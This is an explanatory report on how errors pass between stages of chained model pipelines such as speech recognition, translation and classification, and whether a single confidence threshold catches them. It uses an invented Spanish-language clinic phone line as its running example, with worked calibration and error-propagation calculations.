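# How errors build up in chained model pipelines, and whether one confidence gate catches them

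## What a chained pipeline is and what its confidence gate does

A chained pipeline, or chain, is a sequence of machine-learning models, called stages, in which each model takes the previous one's output as its input. Engineers build chains when good models exist for the parts of a task but not for the whole. Many chains end in a gate, a rule that accepts an output when its confidence score is high enough and otherwise escalates the case to a person or a more careful process. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, describe large language models working behind such gates in fields from medical triage to content moderation.

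Speech translation is the best-studied chain. In its cascaded form, an automatic speech recognition (ASR) system turns speech into text and a machine translation (MT) system translates the text. *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise* (Sperber and Paulik, 2020) traces three decades of this work, from early systems that translated only the recogniser's single best guess, mistakes included, to later models that translate the audio directly. The field also has test sets that pair a recording with a human transcript and translation, so researchers can see which stage an error began in.

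### The phone line

The running example in this report is a clinic with a phone line for Spanish-speaking patients. The clinic, its calls and all its numbers are invented. When a patient leaves a message, an ASR system transcribes it in Spanish, an MT system translates the transcript into English, and a classifier labels the English text urgent or routine. The gate accepts the label if the classifier's confidence is at least 0.90. Otherwise it escalates the call to a bilingual nurse, who listens to the recording. The setting is fairly realistic, since *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a live trial in an Australian health network where 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home.

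Suppose a patient says "No puedo respirar bien" ("I can't breathe well") and the ASR system drops the first word. The MT system correctly translates the resulting transcript, "Puedo respirar bien", as "I can breathe well". The classifier labels this routine with a confidence of 0.97, so the gate accepts it. This is an end-to-end error because the label is wrong for what the patient said. It is also an inherited error because the classifier was wrong only because of the text it received. If it had mislabeled correct input, the error would be local.

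### The gate and its two rates

Write x for a call, s(x) for the score the system attaches to that call's label, and t for the threshold. The gate is then:

accept the label if s(x) ≥ t; otherwise escalate.

On the phone line, t is 0.90. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use the same rule to define a selective classifier, which is a classifier that can abstain. They trace the idea to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition.

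Two numbers describe what a gate does to a set of N calls whose right labels are known:

acceptance rate = (calls with s(x) ≥ t) / N

accepted error rate = (calls with s(x) ≥ t and a wrong label) / (calls with s(x) ≥ t)

Papers on selective prediction usually call the acceptance rate "coverage" and the accepted error rate "risk". "Acceptance rate" is the safer term because "coverage" has another meaning in conformal prediction, a family of methods that output sets of possible answers. Neither number means much alone. For example, a gate that accepts only one easy call in a thousand can have an accepted error rate of zero but save almost no work.

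The definition also depends on what counts as a wrong label. Here, a label is wrong if a bilingual nurse with the recording would judge it wrong for the call. An evaluator who checked labels against the English translations would count the breathing call as a success, and their accepted error rate would leave out every mistake made before the classifier.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. A score is calibrated if, for every value v it takes, outputs with that score have probability v of being right. For example, nine in ten outputs with a score of 0.9 are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks wrong outputs below right ones, regardless of its scale.

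To measure calibration, evaluators usually group outputs by score and compare each group's average score with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by group size, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap. To measure discrimination, they often use the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly drawn right output has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for a score with no ranking power and 1 for a perfect ranking.

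Suppose eight of ten calls return the right label and two return the wrong one. Candidate score A is 0.80 for every call. Candidate score B is 0.99 for each right label and 0.95 for each wrong one.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the eight right labels | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Score on the two wrong labels | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.198 |
| MCE | 0 | 0.95 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Calls accepted at t = 0.90 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
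| Wrong labels among them | none | 2 (20%) |
| Calls accepted at t = 0.97 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Wrong labels among them | none | none |

Score A is perfectly calibrated but useless for gating, because every threshold accepts either all ten calls or none. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) makes the same point about a probe that outputs the base rate for every query. Score B is badly calibrated, and a threshold of 0.90 accepts both errors. But its ranking is perfect, so raising the threshold to 0.97 rejects both errors and keeps every correct call. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, insist on measuring both calibration and ranking, since neither implies the other.

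Recalibration, which maps old scores to new ones so that they match observed accuracy, therefore helps a gate only in a limited way. Rabanser and Papernot show that if a map keeps scores in the same order, the gate accepts the same calls at any given acceptance rate. Such a map could send Score B's 0.99 to 1 and its 0.95 to 0, after which a threshold of 0.90 would work as intended. No map can do this for Score A, because every 0.80 is sent to the same number. After recalibration, a score of 0.90 means that about 90% of the labels with that score are right, but telling right labels from wrong ones takes a score that ranks them better.

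Even with a perfect ranking, a gate must let errors through if it accepts more calls than there are right labels. If eight of ten labels are right, it can accept up to eight calls without an error. If the clinic accepts nine, at least one is wrong (11%), and if it accepts all ten, two are wrong. Rabanser and Papernot use this best case as a benchmark and measure how far real scores fall below it.

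### Where the numbers come from

An automatic speech recognition (ASR) system outputs a transcript made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of the chosen token is its confidence. In *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, Jia and Van hamme (2026) average the token values to get a confidence for each word. On clean audiobook recordings, they found that word confidence differed from accuracy by only 1.67 percentage points on average (the expected calibration error, or ECE), but by 17.91 points in the worst group of scores (the maximum calibration error, or MCE).

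Part of the problem is how recognisers choose words. Beam search, the usual procedure, keeps several candidate transcripts and picks the one with the best total score, so the chosen transcript can contain a token that ranked second or third at its step. Because probabilities sum to one, a token of rank r can have a probability of at most 1/r, so a second-ranked token gets at most 0.5 even when it is right. Jia and Van hamme trained a small separate model on the ranks and scores from the search and cut the word-level MCE to 8.17%. By contrast, *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that Whisper, a widely used recogniser, is well calibrated on clean audio but becomes overconfident as noise increases.

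Scores of this kind don't cover missing words, because a deleted word has no token and therefore no probability. Jia and Van hamme leave deletions out of their experiments for that reason. In the breathing call, the most important word, "no", has no confidence score because it is missing from the transcript.

An MT system also assigns a probability to each token, and these have to be combined into one score per translation. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole sequence, which shrinks with length. Twenty tokens at 0.98 each have a product of 0.67 and an average of 0.98, so the same translation would fail a threshold of 0.90 if the score is the product but pass if it is the average.

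Translation poses a further problem because several outputs can be right. In *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, Dinh and Niehues (2026) give the example of the German "Ich werde anfangen", which can be translated equally well as "I will begin" or "I will start". A model trained on both translations divides its probability between them, so a good translation looks doubtful. Across fifteen combinations of model and test set, Dinh and Niehues found that a translation's probability correlated with its quality at only 0.13 to 0.21 (1 would be perfect).

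Asking a language model to state its confidence avoids the splitting, but Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) found in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* that stated confidence was about as weak as internal probabilities at identifying errors. They had two models use each method to flag wrong tokens in their own translations, and scored the flags with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct. Average F1 ranged from 0.10 to 0.17 depending on method and model, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 for random flagging. Stated and internal confidence barely correlated, so replacing one with the other would change which outputs a gate stops.

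The alternative is a separate estimator, which in translation is called a quality estimation (QE) model. It takes the source text and the translation, with no reference translation, and outputs a score. CometKiwi, a standard QE model, was trained on translations that human annotators had rated from 0 to 100 (*Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, 2025). Commercial pipelines already use such scores to mark translations that need little human attention, according to *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation* (2025). In Dinh and Niehues's tests, CometKiwi's scores had correlations of 0.50 to 0.72 with the quality labels, far higher than raw probability did. The comparison probably overstates CometKiwi's advantage, because the labels came from a model of the same family. On biomedical text, Dinh and Niehues's own method, which needs no human ratings, generally did better.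 This result matters for a clinic. A QE score is a rating, not a probability, so a score of 0.90 does not mean that nine in ten translations with that score are right.

The classifier assigns each class a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the label it chooses. If p is the probability of "urgent", the confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. A call with p = 0.04 is labeled "routine" with confidence 0.96, so the gate accepts it just as it accepts an urgent call with p = 0.96. Sun and colleagues warn against confusing p with confidence, because a language model asked for its confidence gives a number for the label it chose, not for the positive class (here, "urgent").

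They also found that these stated numbers are coarse. Across 25 pairings of model and dataset, a single stated confidence gave a gate between 1 and 13 distinct levels at which to operate. If the phone line's classifier only ever produced 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, thresholds of 0.91 and 0.95 would have the same effect. Combining the answers to ten sub-questions gave more than a hundred levels for most models, but required ten times as many queries.

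### Three places to read confidence

Let a be the recording, w the Spanish transcript, e the English text and y the label. The chain runs a → w → e → y, and the gate's s(x) can come from three places.

One option is to take a confidence score from every stage. The ASR system scores the transcript given the audio, s₁(a, w); the MT system or a QE model provides s₂(w, e); and the classifier provides s₃(e, y). The builder must then combine the scores, for instance by taking the lowest, multiplying them, or setting a threshold for each.

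The phone line takes the simpler approach of reading only the last stage, so s(x) is s₃(e, y), the classifier's confidence in its label for the English text. This score needs no extra computation, and it rates the output that the clinic acts on.

The remaining option is an estimator outside the chain, s(a, y), that compares the final output with the original input. In *Leveraging Data to Say No*, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) attach external scorers to image-captioning models because they hypothesize that a different model is unlikely to score the first model's errors as correct. The simplest version of their scorer was rather weak.

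For speech translation, *SpeechQE* (Han, Duh and Carpuat, 2024) distinguishes quality estimators that compare the translation with a text from those that compare it with the audio. A text-based estimator can appear to check the whole chain if an ASR system first transcribes the recording, but it then compares the translation with a transcript that may itself be wrong. In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced human transcripts with Whisper's, which had a word error rate of 24.4%. The rank correlation between the scores of CometKiwi, a text-based estimator, and human ratings fell from 0.328 to 0.278 for English to German and from 0.364 to 0.294 for English to Chinese.

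Estimators that take the audio directly are improving. *HydraQE* (Krahn and Fosler-Lussier, 2026) describes one that was entered in a 2026 shared task on scoring speech translation. It averaged a rank correlation of 0.291, slightly above the 0.285 for CometKiwi with human transcripts, though both correlations are modest. These estimators also score translations, so on the phone line they would check the first two stages but not the label.

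Any of these numbers can go into the same formula and be compared with the same threshold of 0.90, but different errors affect them. In the breathing call, the MT system and the classifier received the same text they would have received from a patient who was breathing well, so s₂ and s₃ are the same in both cases (assuming the models give the same output for the same input). Only a score that depends on the audio could differ, and the missing word contributes nothing to s₁. Someone building the gate needs to know which of the three (the stage scores, the last stage's score or a whole-chain estimate) tracks end-to-end error closely enough to decide which calls nobody will check.

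## Measuring how errors pass from one stage to the next

To test whether a confidence score tracks end-to-end error, an evaluator needs cases where they know which final outputs are wrong and where each error began. Building this set takes human work, because every stage needs its own correct answers. On the phone line, a bilingual nurse would write a correct Spanish transcript, English translation and label for each call in a random sample of recordings. The nurse would choose the label from the recording, not from the chain's English text. The sample should also include calls that the gate would accept, because nobody normally checks those. Few public test sets have correct answers for every stage, though the French–English corpus that Le and colleagues built to study word confidence comes close.

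The evaluator also has to decide what makes a transcript or translation wrong. The usual measure for transcripts is the word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. WER counts all word errors equally. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, argue that such overall rates don't show how the errors affect a transcript. They examined an open-source recogniser's transcripts of thirteen men with non-standard British accents. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts, and many of them replaced a content word, such as a verb or proper noun, with a similar-sounding word.

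On the phone line, a transcript or translation counts as wrong if it changes the meaning of what the patient said. By this standard, dropping "no" is an error but dropping "eh" is not, though both add the same amount to the word error rate (WER).

### Replacing a stage's output with the correct one

Once the evaluator has the correct answers, they can use oracle substitution, replacing one stage's output with the human-made correct version and running the rest of the chain from there. For the phone line, this takes three runs on the same calls.

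| Run | What the evaluator feeds in | Stages that run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The recording | ASR, MT, classifier |
| 2 | The correct transcript | MT, classifier |
| 3 | The correct translation | Classifier |

Comparing the three labels for a call then shows where an error came from:

- If the label is wrong in run 1 and right in run 2, the classifier inherited the error from the transcript.
- If the label is wrong in runs 1 and 2 and right in run 3, the classifier inherited it from the MT system, which failed even with a correct transcript.
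- If the label is wrong in all three runs, the classifier made a local error.

In the breathing call, run 2 starts from "No puedo respirar bien". The MT system translates this as "I can't breathe well" and the classifier labels it urgent, so the evaluator can attribute the error to the ASR system.

Researchers in speech translation have long used this method on whole test sets. Sperber, Neubig and colleagues applied it to Spanish telephone conversations in *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019). They scored the English output with BLEU, which measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with human translations, from 0 to 100. Their cascade scored 58.15 with human transcripts and 32.45 with the recogniser's own, so recognition errors lowered its score by 44%. When they added 10% random noise to the recogniser's transcripts, the score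 fell to 25.67. Recognisers have improved much since 2019, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current systems, but the procedure is the same.

An average like this doesn't show which cases went wrong, but a gate acts on individual cases. Bao (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, counts a question as degraded if the system answers it correctly from clean text but incorrectly from the ASR transcript. To check that a gap between two runs isn't an accident of the sample, Bao uses a paired bootstrap, which redraws the questions at random 10,000 times, keeping each question's two results together, and records how much the gap varies.

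Substitution can also make a final output worse. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), people corrected the outputs of the three components of an image-captioning system (visual detection, language generation and caption ranking) to see how the captions changed. The paper lists "non-monotonic error propagation", where a better output from one component can lead to a worse final result, among the obstacles to assigning blame. On the phone line, this would be a call labelled correctly in run 1 and incorrectly in run 3, because a faulty text happened to push the classifier towards the right answer. An evaluator who only compares totals will subtract these cases from the inherited errors and report too few inherited errors, so it is better to count the two groups separately.

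Some stages produce nothing that a person could correct, such as a list of numerical features computed from an image. For these, Chowdhury, Magdon-Ismail and Yener (2019), in *Quantifying contribution and propagation of error from computational steps*, use a deliberately uninformed choice of algorithm in place of the correct output. They try each candidate algorithm for a step in turn, optimise the rest of the pipeline around it, and average the resulting errors. The step's contribution is the amount by which this average exceeds the best pipeline's error. They then insert naive algorithms from outside the pipeline to estimate how much error a step passes on.

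Swapping models applies the same idea with less effort. In *NaijaS2ST*, Maltais, Jeon and colleagues (2026) paired one recogniser with several MT models to see where their cascades for Nigerian languages lost quality. When they replaced the translation model NLLB with Tiny Aya, the quality score for Yorùbá to English fell from 50.6 to 35.5, while the score for Hausa only fell from 54.1 to 52.5. The choice of MT model mattered far more for Yorùbá, partly because Tiny Aya often added stray commentary to its output for Yorùbá. These methods show how much a stage matters on average, but a gate builder needs correct outputs to identify which calls inherited errors.

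### Why multiplying success rates misleads

Many people estimate a chain's accuracy by multiplying the success rates of its stages. If three stages each fail on 10% of cases and the failures are independent, all three succeed on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of cases. Without independence, the figure can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It is 90% if the stages all fail on the same cases, for example because one caller in ten speaks a dialect that none of the models handles well. It is 70% if no two stages ever fail on the same case. For K stages with failure rates f₁ to f_K, the bounds are:

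1 − (f₁ + … + f_K) ≤ share of cases on which every stage succeeds ≤ 1 − (the largest f)

If the failure rates sum to more than 1, the lower bound is simply 0.

Even when this share is exact, it is different from the chain's accuracy, because the final output can be right although a stage failed. Suppose the English text says that a patient's chest pain began on Thursday when it began on Tuesday. The translation is wrong, but the label is still urgent. To allow for such cases, let e_k be the share of cases with a wrong output after stage k. Then:

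e_k = e_(k−1) h_k + (1 − e_(k−1)) n_k

Here h_k is the chance that a wrong input to stage k leads to a wrong output, and n_k is the stage's local error rate, the chance that a correct input leads to a wrong output. The first term covers cases that came in wrong and stayed wrong, and the second covers new errors. The recursion starts from e₀ = 0 because the recording is correct by definition.

For the phone line, suppose the nurse has worked through 1,000 calls and counted these errors:

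| Stage | Input it received | Calls | Wrong outputs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | Recording | 1,000 | 80 | n₁ = 8% |
| MT | Wrong transcript | 80 | 80 | h₂ = 100% |
| MT | Correct transcript | 920 | 46 | n₂ = 5% |
| Classifier | Faulty English text | 126 | 42 | h₃ = 33.3% |
| Classifier | Correct English text | 874 | 35 | n₃ = 4% |

All 80 wrong transcripts led to wrong translations because the MT system receives only the transcript. It also mistranslated 46 of the other 920, so the classifier received 126 faulty texts (e₂ = 12.6%). It mislabeled a third of these (42). When the nurse gave the classifier correct translations of those 42 calls, it labeled every one correctly, so all 42 errors are inherited. The classifier also made 35 local errors on the 874 correct texts, for a total of 77 wrong labels (e₃ = 7.7%).

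Multiplying the success rates gives 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.96 = 83.9%, which suggests an error rate of 16.1%, more than twice the true figure. Some stage did fail on 161 calls (126 with a faulty text and 35 with a local classifier error), but the label was still right on 84 of the 126 calls with a faulty text, which leaves 161 − 84 = 77 calls with a wrong label. The product rule overestimates the error rate because it assumes that h in the recursion is 1 at every stage, meaning that a later stage never gets a right result from a wrong input.

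That assumption is reasonable for some chains and poor for others. A translation has to convey everything the speaker said, so an MT system can rarely recover from a wrong transcript. A classifier with two labels discards most of what it reads, and errors in the discarded part do no harm. Most calls to a clinic are also routine, so a classifier that learned nothing useful from a faulty text would usually be right if it answered "routine". The rate among urgent calls could therefore be much higher than an overall h₃ of one third, so the evaluator should measure h₃ separately for each label. This takes a fairly large sample. With 126 faulty texts, the 95% margin of error on h₃ is about eight percentage points either way, and only some of those texts come from urgent calls.

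The product rule can also understate the error when the success rates come from cleaner inputs than the chain provides. A vendor may have measured a recogniser on audiobooks, and a clinic may have tested its classifier on professional translations. A machine translation can have the right meaning and still be clumsy enough to confuse the classifier. Suppose the classifier erred on 10% of the 874 correct machine translations instead of the 4% measured on professional ones, and every faulty text also led to a wrong label. Then 126 + 87 = 213 labels would be wrong, or 21.3%, while the product of the measured rates would still give 16.1%. The product also understates the error if failures in different stages tend to hit different cases. In the example of three stages that each fail 10% of the time, up to 30% of outputs could be wrong, compared with the product's 27.1%.

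The recursion can also help with planning, as long as the other rates stay the same when one part of the chain changes. With perfect transcripts, the phone line's wrong labels would fall from 77 to about 55. A classifier that made no local errors would reduce them to 42, and one that was misled by faulty transcripts half as often would reduce them to 56, nearly the same improvement as perfect speech recognition. The recursion does not show how many of the 77 errors the gate stops, because that depends on the scores those calls get.

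### How often a wrong transcript does harm

The phone line's numbers are invented, but *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most useful evidence about h in real chains. In September 2026, Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues released a test set of 2,001 spoken questions in Telugu, an Indian language, taken from quiz videos on YouTube. Each question has a recording, a human-checked transcript, a human English translation, and a reference answer. They put the questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's language model, in several forms, and Gemini also rated the answers from 1 to 5 against the reference. In a check on 400 answers from several models, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.86 with those of human judges.

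| Form of the question | Average answer score |
|---|---|
| Correct Telugu text | 3.63 |
| English translation made by a person | 3.52 |
| Telugu transcript from ASR | 3.40 or 3.09, depending on the recogniser |
| Correct Telugu text, machine-translated into English | 3.05 or 2.74, depending on the MT system |
| ASR transcript, machine-translated into English | 2.44 to 2.80 |

The two recognisers had WERs of 30.25% and 35.23%, or roughly two word errors per question, as questions averaged about seven words. Yet most answers scored the same as with the correct text. Akkiraju and colleagues compared answers question by question for the better recogniser and found that 83.3% scored the same, 11.9% worse and 4.8% better. Many of the word errors were probably small, since only about 10% of characters were wrong. Others did no harm because Gemini couldn't answer the question from the correct text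 either, so the 83.3% overstates how well the chain copes with errors. Some of the 4.8% is probably chance variation in the answers or their ratings.

When an error did matter, it could make the question unrecognisable. The recogniser turned "What causes ringworm?" into something like "Is Samar caused by hunting?", and Gemini answered "heat" instead of "fungus".

In Akkiraju and colleagues' results, scores fall at each stage, but the losses roughly add up rather than multiply, although they conclude that errors compound from stage to stage. With the better recogniser and the weaker MT system, ASR errors alone lowered the score by 0.23 points, MT errors alone lowered it by 0.89, and the two together lowered it by 1.12. For the other three combinations, the joint loss ranged from 0.24 points below the sum of the separate losses to 0.02 points above it. There is therefore little sign that the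 MT systems amplified the recognisers' mistakes.

An extra stage can improve the final result despite adding errors. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model, scored 2.01 on the correct Telugu text and 2.13 on ASR transcripts machine-translated into English. Presumably it handles English so much better than Telugu that the gain outweighed the errors from transcription and translation.

The harm from transcription errors also depends on how many there are. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) turned 1,500 written Korean questions into synthetic speech and added noise at seven levels. They then gave transcripts of this speech to four language models, along with a passage containing the answer. They scored each answer with F1, which measures its overlap with the reference answer. With light noise, the models kept about 99% of the F1 they reached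 with correct questions. They kept about 96% when 7% of characters were wrong, but only about 67% when half were. These shares were similar for stronger and weaker models, which suggests that the heavily garbled transcripts had lost the information the models needed.

Jung and Choi also tried telling the models that the question was an ASR output that might contain errors, and asking them to infer what the speaker meant. This changed the scores of the two largest models by less than one percentage point and made the two smaller models worse. The result gives little reason to rely on a prompt warning in a chain like the phone line, even though it is an obvious fix and easy to add.

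Even when the character error rate is low, one wrong character can change the meaning of a Korean question, because many Korean words contain syllables that each carry their own meaning. In one case, a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became one about the calendar of the "first dynasty".

Bao found a similar pattern in English, using synthetic speech in four accents and systems that look up documents before they answer. In one set of questions that require facts from several documents, read in a Nigerian accent, almost none were degraded when the WER was below 5%. Above 20%, the simplest system lost 25.2% of the questions and the most elaborate one lost 37.8%. Most of the damage came from names, as 87% to 96% of the degraded questions in this set had a corrupted name in the transcript. This fits Harrington and colleagues' finding that substitutions often affect proper nouns.

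Bao concludes that more elaborate systems amplify ASR errors, because they use the names in a question at more steps, but the measured amplification is modest. A system that answers more questions correctly from clean text has more right answers to lose, so the losses are better compared as a share of each system's clean-text score. In the same test, the elaborate system's F1 fell 30%, from 0.645 to 0.450, and the simple system's fell 29%, from 0.468 to 0.331. On the other two question sets, the elaborate system lost 19% on each, and the simple one lost 17% and 15%. The elaborate system still gave better answers in every accent. Someone choosing between two classifiers for the phone line should therefore compare e₃, the final error rate, because a classifier with a higher h₃ can still be the better one if its local error rate is low enough.

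### Whether one direct model avoids the problem

One way to prevent errors from passing between stages is to replace the pipeline with a single model. A direct speech translation model does not produce a transcript, so there are no transcription errors to pass on. Recent comparisons have produced conflicting results on whether this leads to better translations.

The largest study whose results favor cascades is *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, December 2025). Its test suite, Hearing to Translate, covers 22 systems, 16 benchmarks and 13 language pairs. Twelve of the systems were cascades, six were speech language models (language models that take audio as input), and four were older direct models. Cascades were the most reliable overall, though the best speech models matched or beat them in several settings. Human ratings on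 a small sample gave the same order, but the differences were small. The best cascade scored 81.7 out of 100, a speech model 80.4 and an older direct model 78.3.

Noise was the main exception. When Papi and colleagues added background sound, all but one of the speech models were at least as robust as the cascades. Inspecting the outputs by hand, they found that the recognisers often produced text that didn't match the audio. The language models translating that text had no access to the audio, so they repeated the errors or made them worse. In these cases h₂ was close to 1. This matters for a phone line, where callers may be outdoors or on a bad connection.

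*NaijaS2ST*, published in April 2026, points the other way. Maltais and colleagues recorded speech in Hausa, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin and Yorùbá and compared cascades with direct systems. For translation into English text, quality scores on the three languages that all the systems below could handle were:

| System | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade (Omnilingual-ASR, then NLLB) | 54.1 | 42.9 | 50.6 |
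| SeamlessM4T, a direct model fine-tuned for each language | 54.9 | 52.4 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3.1, given the audio and a few examples | 69.4 | 56.2 | 65.9 |

Much of the gap in the table may come from the strength of the models rather than the missing transcript. Gemini 3.1 is a leading commercial model, while the cascade consists of a recogniser with about one billion parameters and an MT model with 3.3 billion. Direct systems also differ widely from one another. When bilingual speakers rated translations into spoken English, Gemini (with a separate model to read its text aloud) averaged 88.4 out of 100, the cascade 65.7 and a fine-tuned SeamlessM4T 30.8. That version of SeamlessM4T was older than the one in the table and did not support Hausa, where its rating was 4.1.

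Comparisons that hold the language model fixed are better evidence. Papi and colleagues compared Qwen3-Omni, a speech model, with cascades in which the text-only version of the same language model translated the transcripts. On FLEURS, which contains clean read speech, Qwen3-Omni scored 94.4 for translation from English and 93.5 into English, while the best of these cascades scored 93.1 and 92.1. On two other benchmarks, a cascade scored slightly higher in one direction. In a similar comparison by Jung and Choi on Korean questions, a speech model beat its matching cascade by 0.037 F1 on clean audio and by 0.112 in the heaviest noise. These results suggest that skipping the transcript helps a little on clean speech and more on noisy speech.

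Results on other tasks and metrics are mixed. For recognising names and other entities in spoken Arabic, *CV-18 NER* (2026) reports an error rate of 37.0 for the best direct model and 51.3 for the best pipeline, where a recognition mistake inside a name usually made the extracted name wrong too. On the Telugu questions, Gemini averaged 3.28 when it heard the recording, compared with 3.40 when it used the better recogniser's transcripts and 3.09 when it used the other's. Koudounas, Futami and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models*, tested 1,248 combinations of system and language and found no dominant architecture. The best and worst differed by only a few points in translation quality.

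Training data explains some of the disagreement. Sperber and colleagues showed in 2019 that a direct model beat a cascade when both had 139,000 training sentences (35.30 BLEU against 32.45) and lost when both had half as many (24.68 against 26.52). Direct models train on recordings paired with translations, which are scarce, while a cascade can learn from transcribed speech and translated text separately. Extensive general training has reduced this handicap for large speech models, which may be why Gemini does well even on languages with little paired data.

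A direct model can still make speech recognition errors. Asked aloud for the state fruit of Telangana, Gemini named a festival, apparently because the Telugu words for "fruit" and "festival" sound alike. A recogniser makes the same sort of error, but a direct model produces no transcript in which an evaluator could find it. For this reason, Sperber and colleagues had to leave their direct model out of the substitution experiment. They also built a compromise, a model that produces a transcript but passes only a summary of the relevant audio to its translation part. Noise in the transcript hurt this model less than it hurt the cascade, but correct transcripts also helped it less, raising its score only from 35.31 to 40.70. When they gave the model some transcript information as well, it translated better (36.70) and became about as sensitive to transcript errors as their other two-part models.

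For the phone line, a direct speech translation model would replace the first two stages and leave a two-stage chain, since the classifier still needs English text. The recursion shows how accurate the new model would have to be. The current chain gives the classifier a faulty text on 12.6% of calls, so a direct model with a lower rate would reduce the number of wrong labels if its faults also misled the classifier one time in three. If they misled it half the time, the rate would have to be below about 8%. Its faults could well be of a different kind, because in Papi and colleagues' human evaluation the speech model left something out ten times and the cascade six. Those counts are small, but the fault in the breathing call was also an omission.

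## Checking whether a stage's own confidence predicts the final error

Stage scores are the easiest input to give a gate, because most recognisers, MT systems and classifiers can output them without extra computation. A stage score is useful only if it predicts the stage's own errors and those errors change the final output. A score that predicts stage errors well can still be of little use to a gate if those errors rarely affect the output.

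Suppose two patients leave the same phone message: "Eh, tomé demasiada warfarina" ("Um, I took too much warfarin", a blood thinner). The ASR system transcribes "eh" as "y" ("and") in the first call and "warfarina" as "harina" ("flour") in the second. Each misheard word has a confidence of 0.62, and all the other words score above 0.95. The classifier correctly labels the first call urgent, but it labels the second routine because the transcript is about eating too much flour. A gate based on the lowest word score has to treat the two calls alike.

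Let c be the calibrated confidence of a word, and h the chance that an error in that word makes the label wrong. The chance that the word causes a wrong label is then:

(1 − c) × h

Suppose a speech recogniser mishears a filler word in one call and a drug name in another, and reports the same confidence, c = 0.62, for both. If c is calibrated, the chance that each word is wrong is 1 − c = 0.38. Let h be the chance that a misheard word causes an error in the final output. If h is close to 0 for the filler and 0.9 for the drug name, the chances of a final error from these words are about 0% and 34%. The recogniser only provides c, so even a perfectly calibrated score would not distinguish the two calls.

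### Whether a recogniser's score predicts its own errors

*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested whether low word-confidence scores marked wrong words when nine recognisers (eight commercial services and Whisper) transcribed 90 three-minute English recordings. AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.87. Even with the best threshold for each transcript, only 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong, and the flags missed 36% to 64% of the errors. These figures exclude 7,489 words the recognisers omitted.

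The best threshold also differed between recognisers, from 0.55 on average for one service to 0.94 for another, so a clinic that changes its ASR supplier can't keep its old threshold. Confidence averaged over a whole recording was more informative than confidence in single words, and its rank correlation with WER ranged from −0.42 to −0.88. The average is therefore useful for a gate that accepts or escalates whole calls, but it can hide one misheard drug name.

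Noise makes confidence scores less reliable. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* measures this effect in a medium-sized English version of Whisper, using 400 test sentences mixed with speech-like noise at 29 levels. It defines a token as overconfident if it is wrong and its softmax confidence is at least 0.7. The noise level is a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). At 0 dB, speech and noise are equally powerful, and at −10 dB the noise is ten times as powerful as the speech.

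| Signal-to-noise ratio | ECE | ECE after correction | Overconfident tokens | Overconfident tokens after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB | 0.041 | 0.034 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 0 to 5 dB | 0.036 | 0.046 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 0.038 | 0.076 | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 0.057 | 0.052 | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| −15 to −10 dB | 0.112 | 0.061 | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| −18 to −15 dB | 0.240 | 0.135 | 22.4% | 10.2% |

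Whisper's error rate starts to rise at about 0 dB, but its calibration holds until about −5 dB. Between those levels, its confidence falls in line with its accuracy. In heavier noise, its confidence doesn't fall enough to reflect the added errors, and in the worst band more than a fifth of all tokens are wrong with high confidence.

The proposed correction uses a small classifier to flag tokens that are likely to be overconfident, based on each token's probabilities, its identity and a summary of the audio. A second small network then sets a "temperature" above 1 for each flagged token. Dividing the token's raw scores by this number before the softmax lowers its confidence. Unflagged tokens keep their original confidence. Over all sentences at −5 dB or below, this correction cut the ECE from 0.086 to 0.036.

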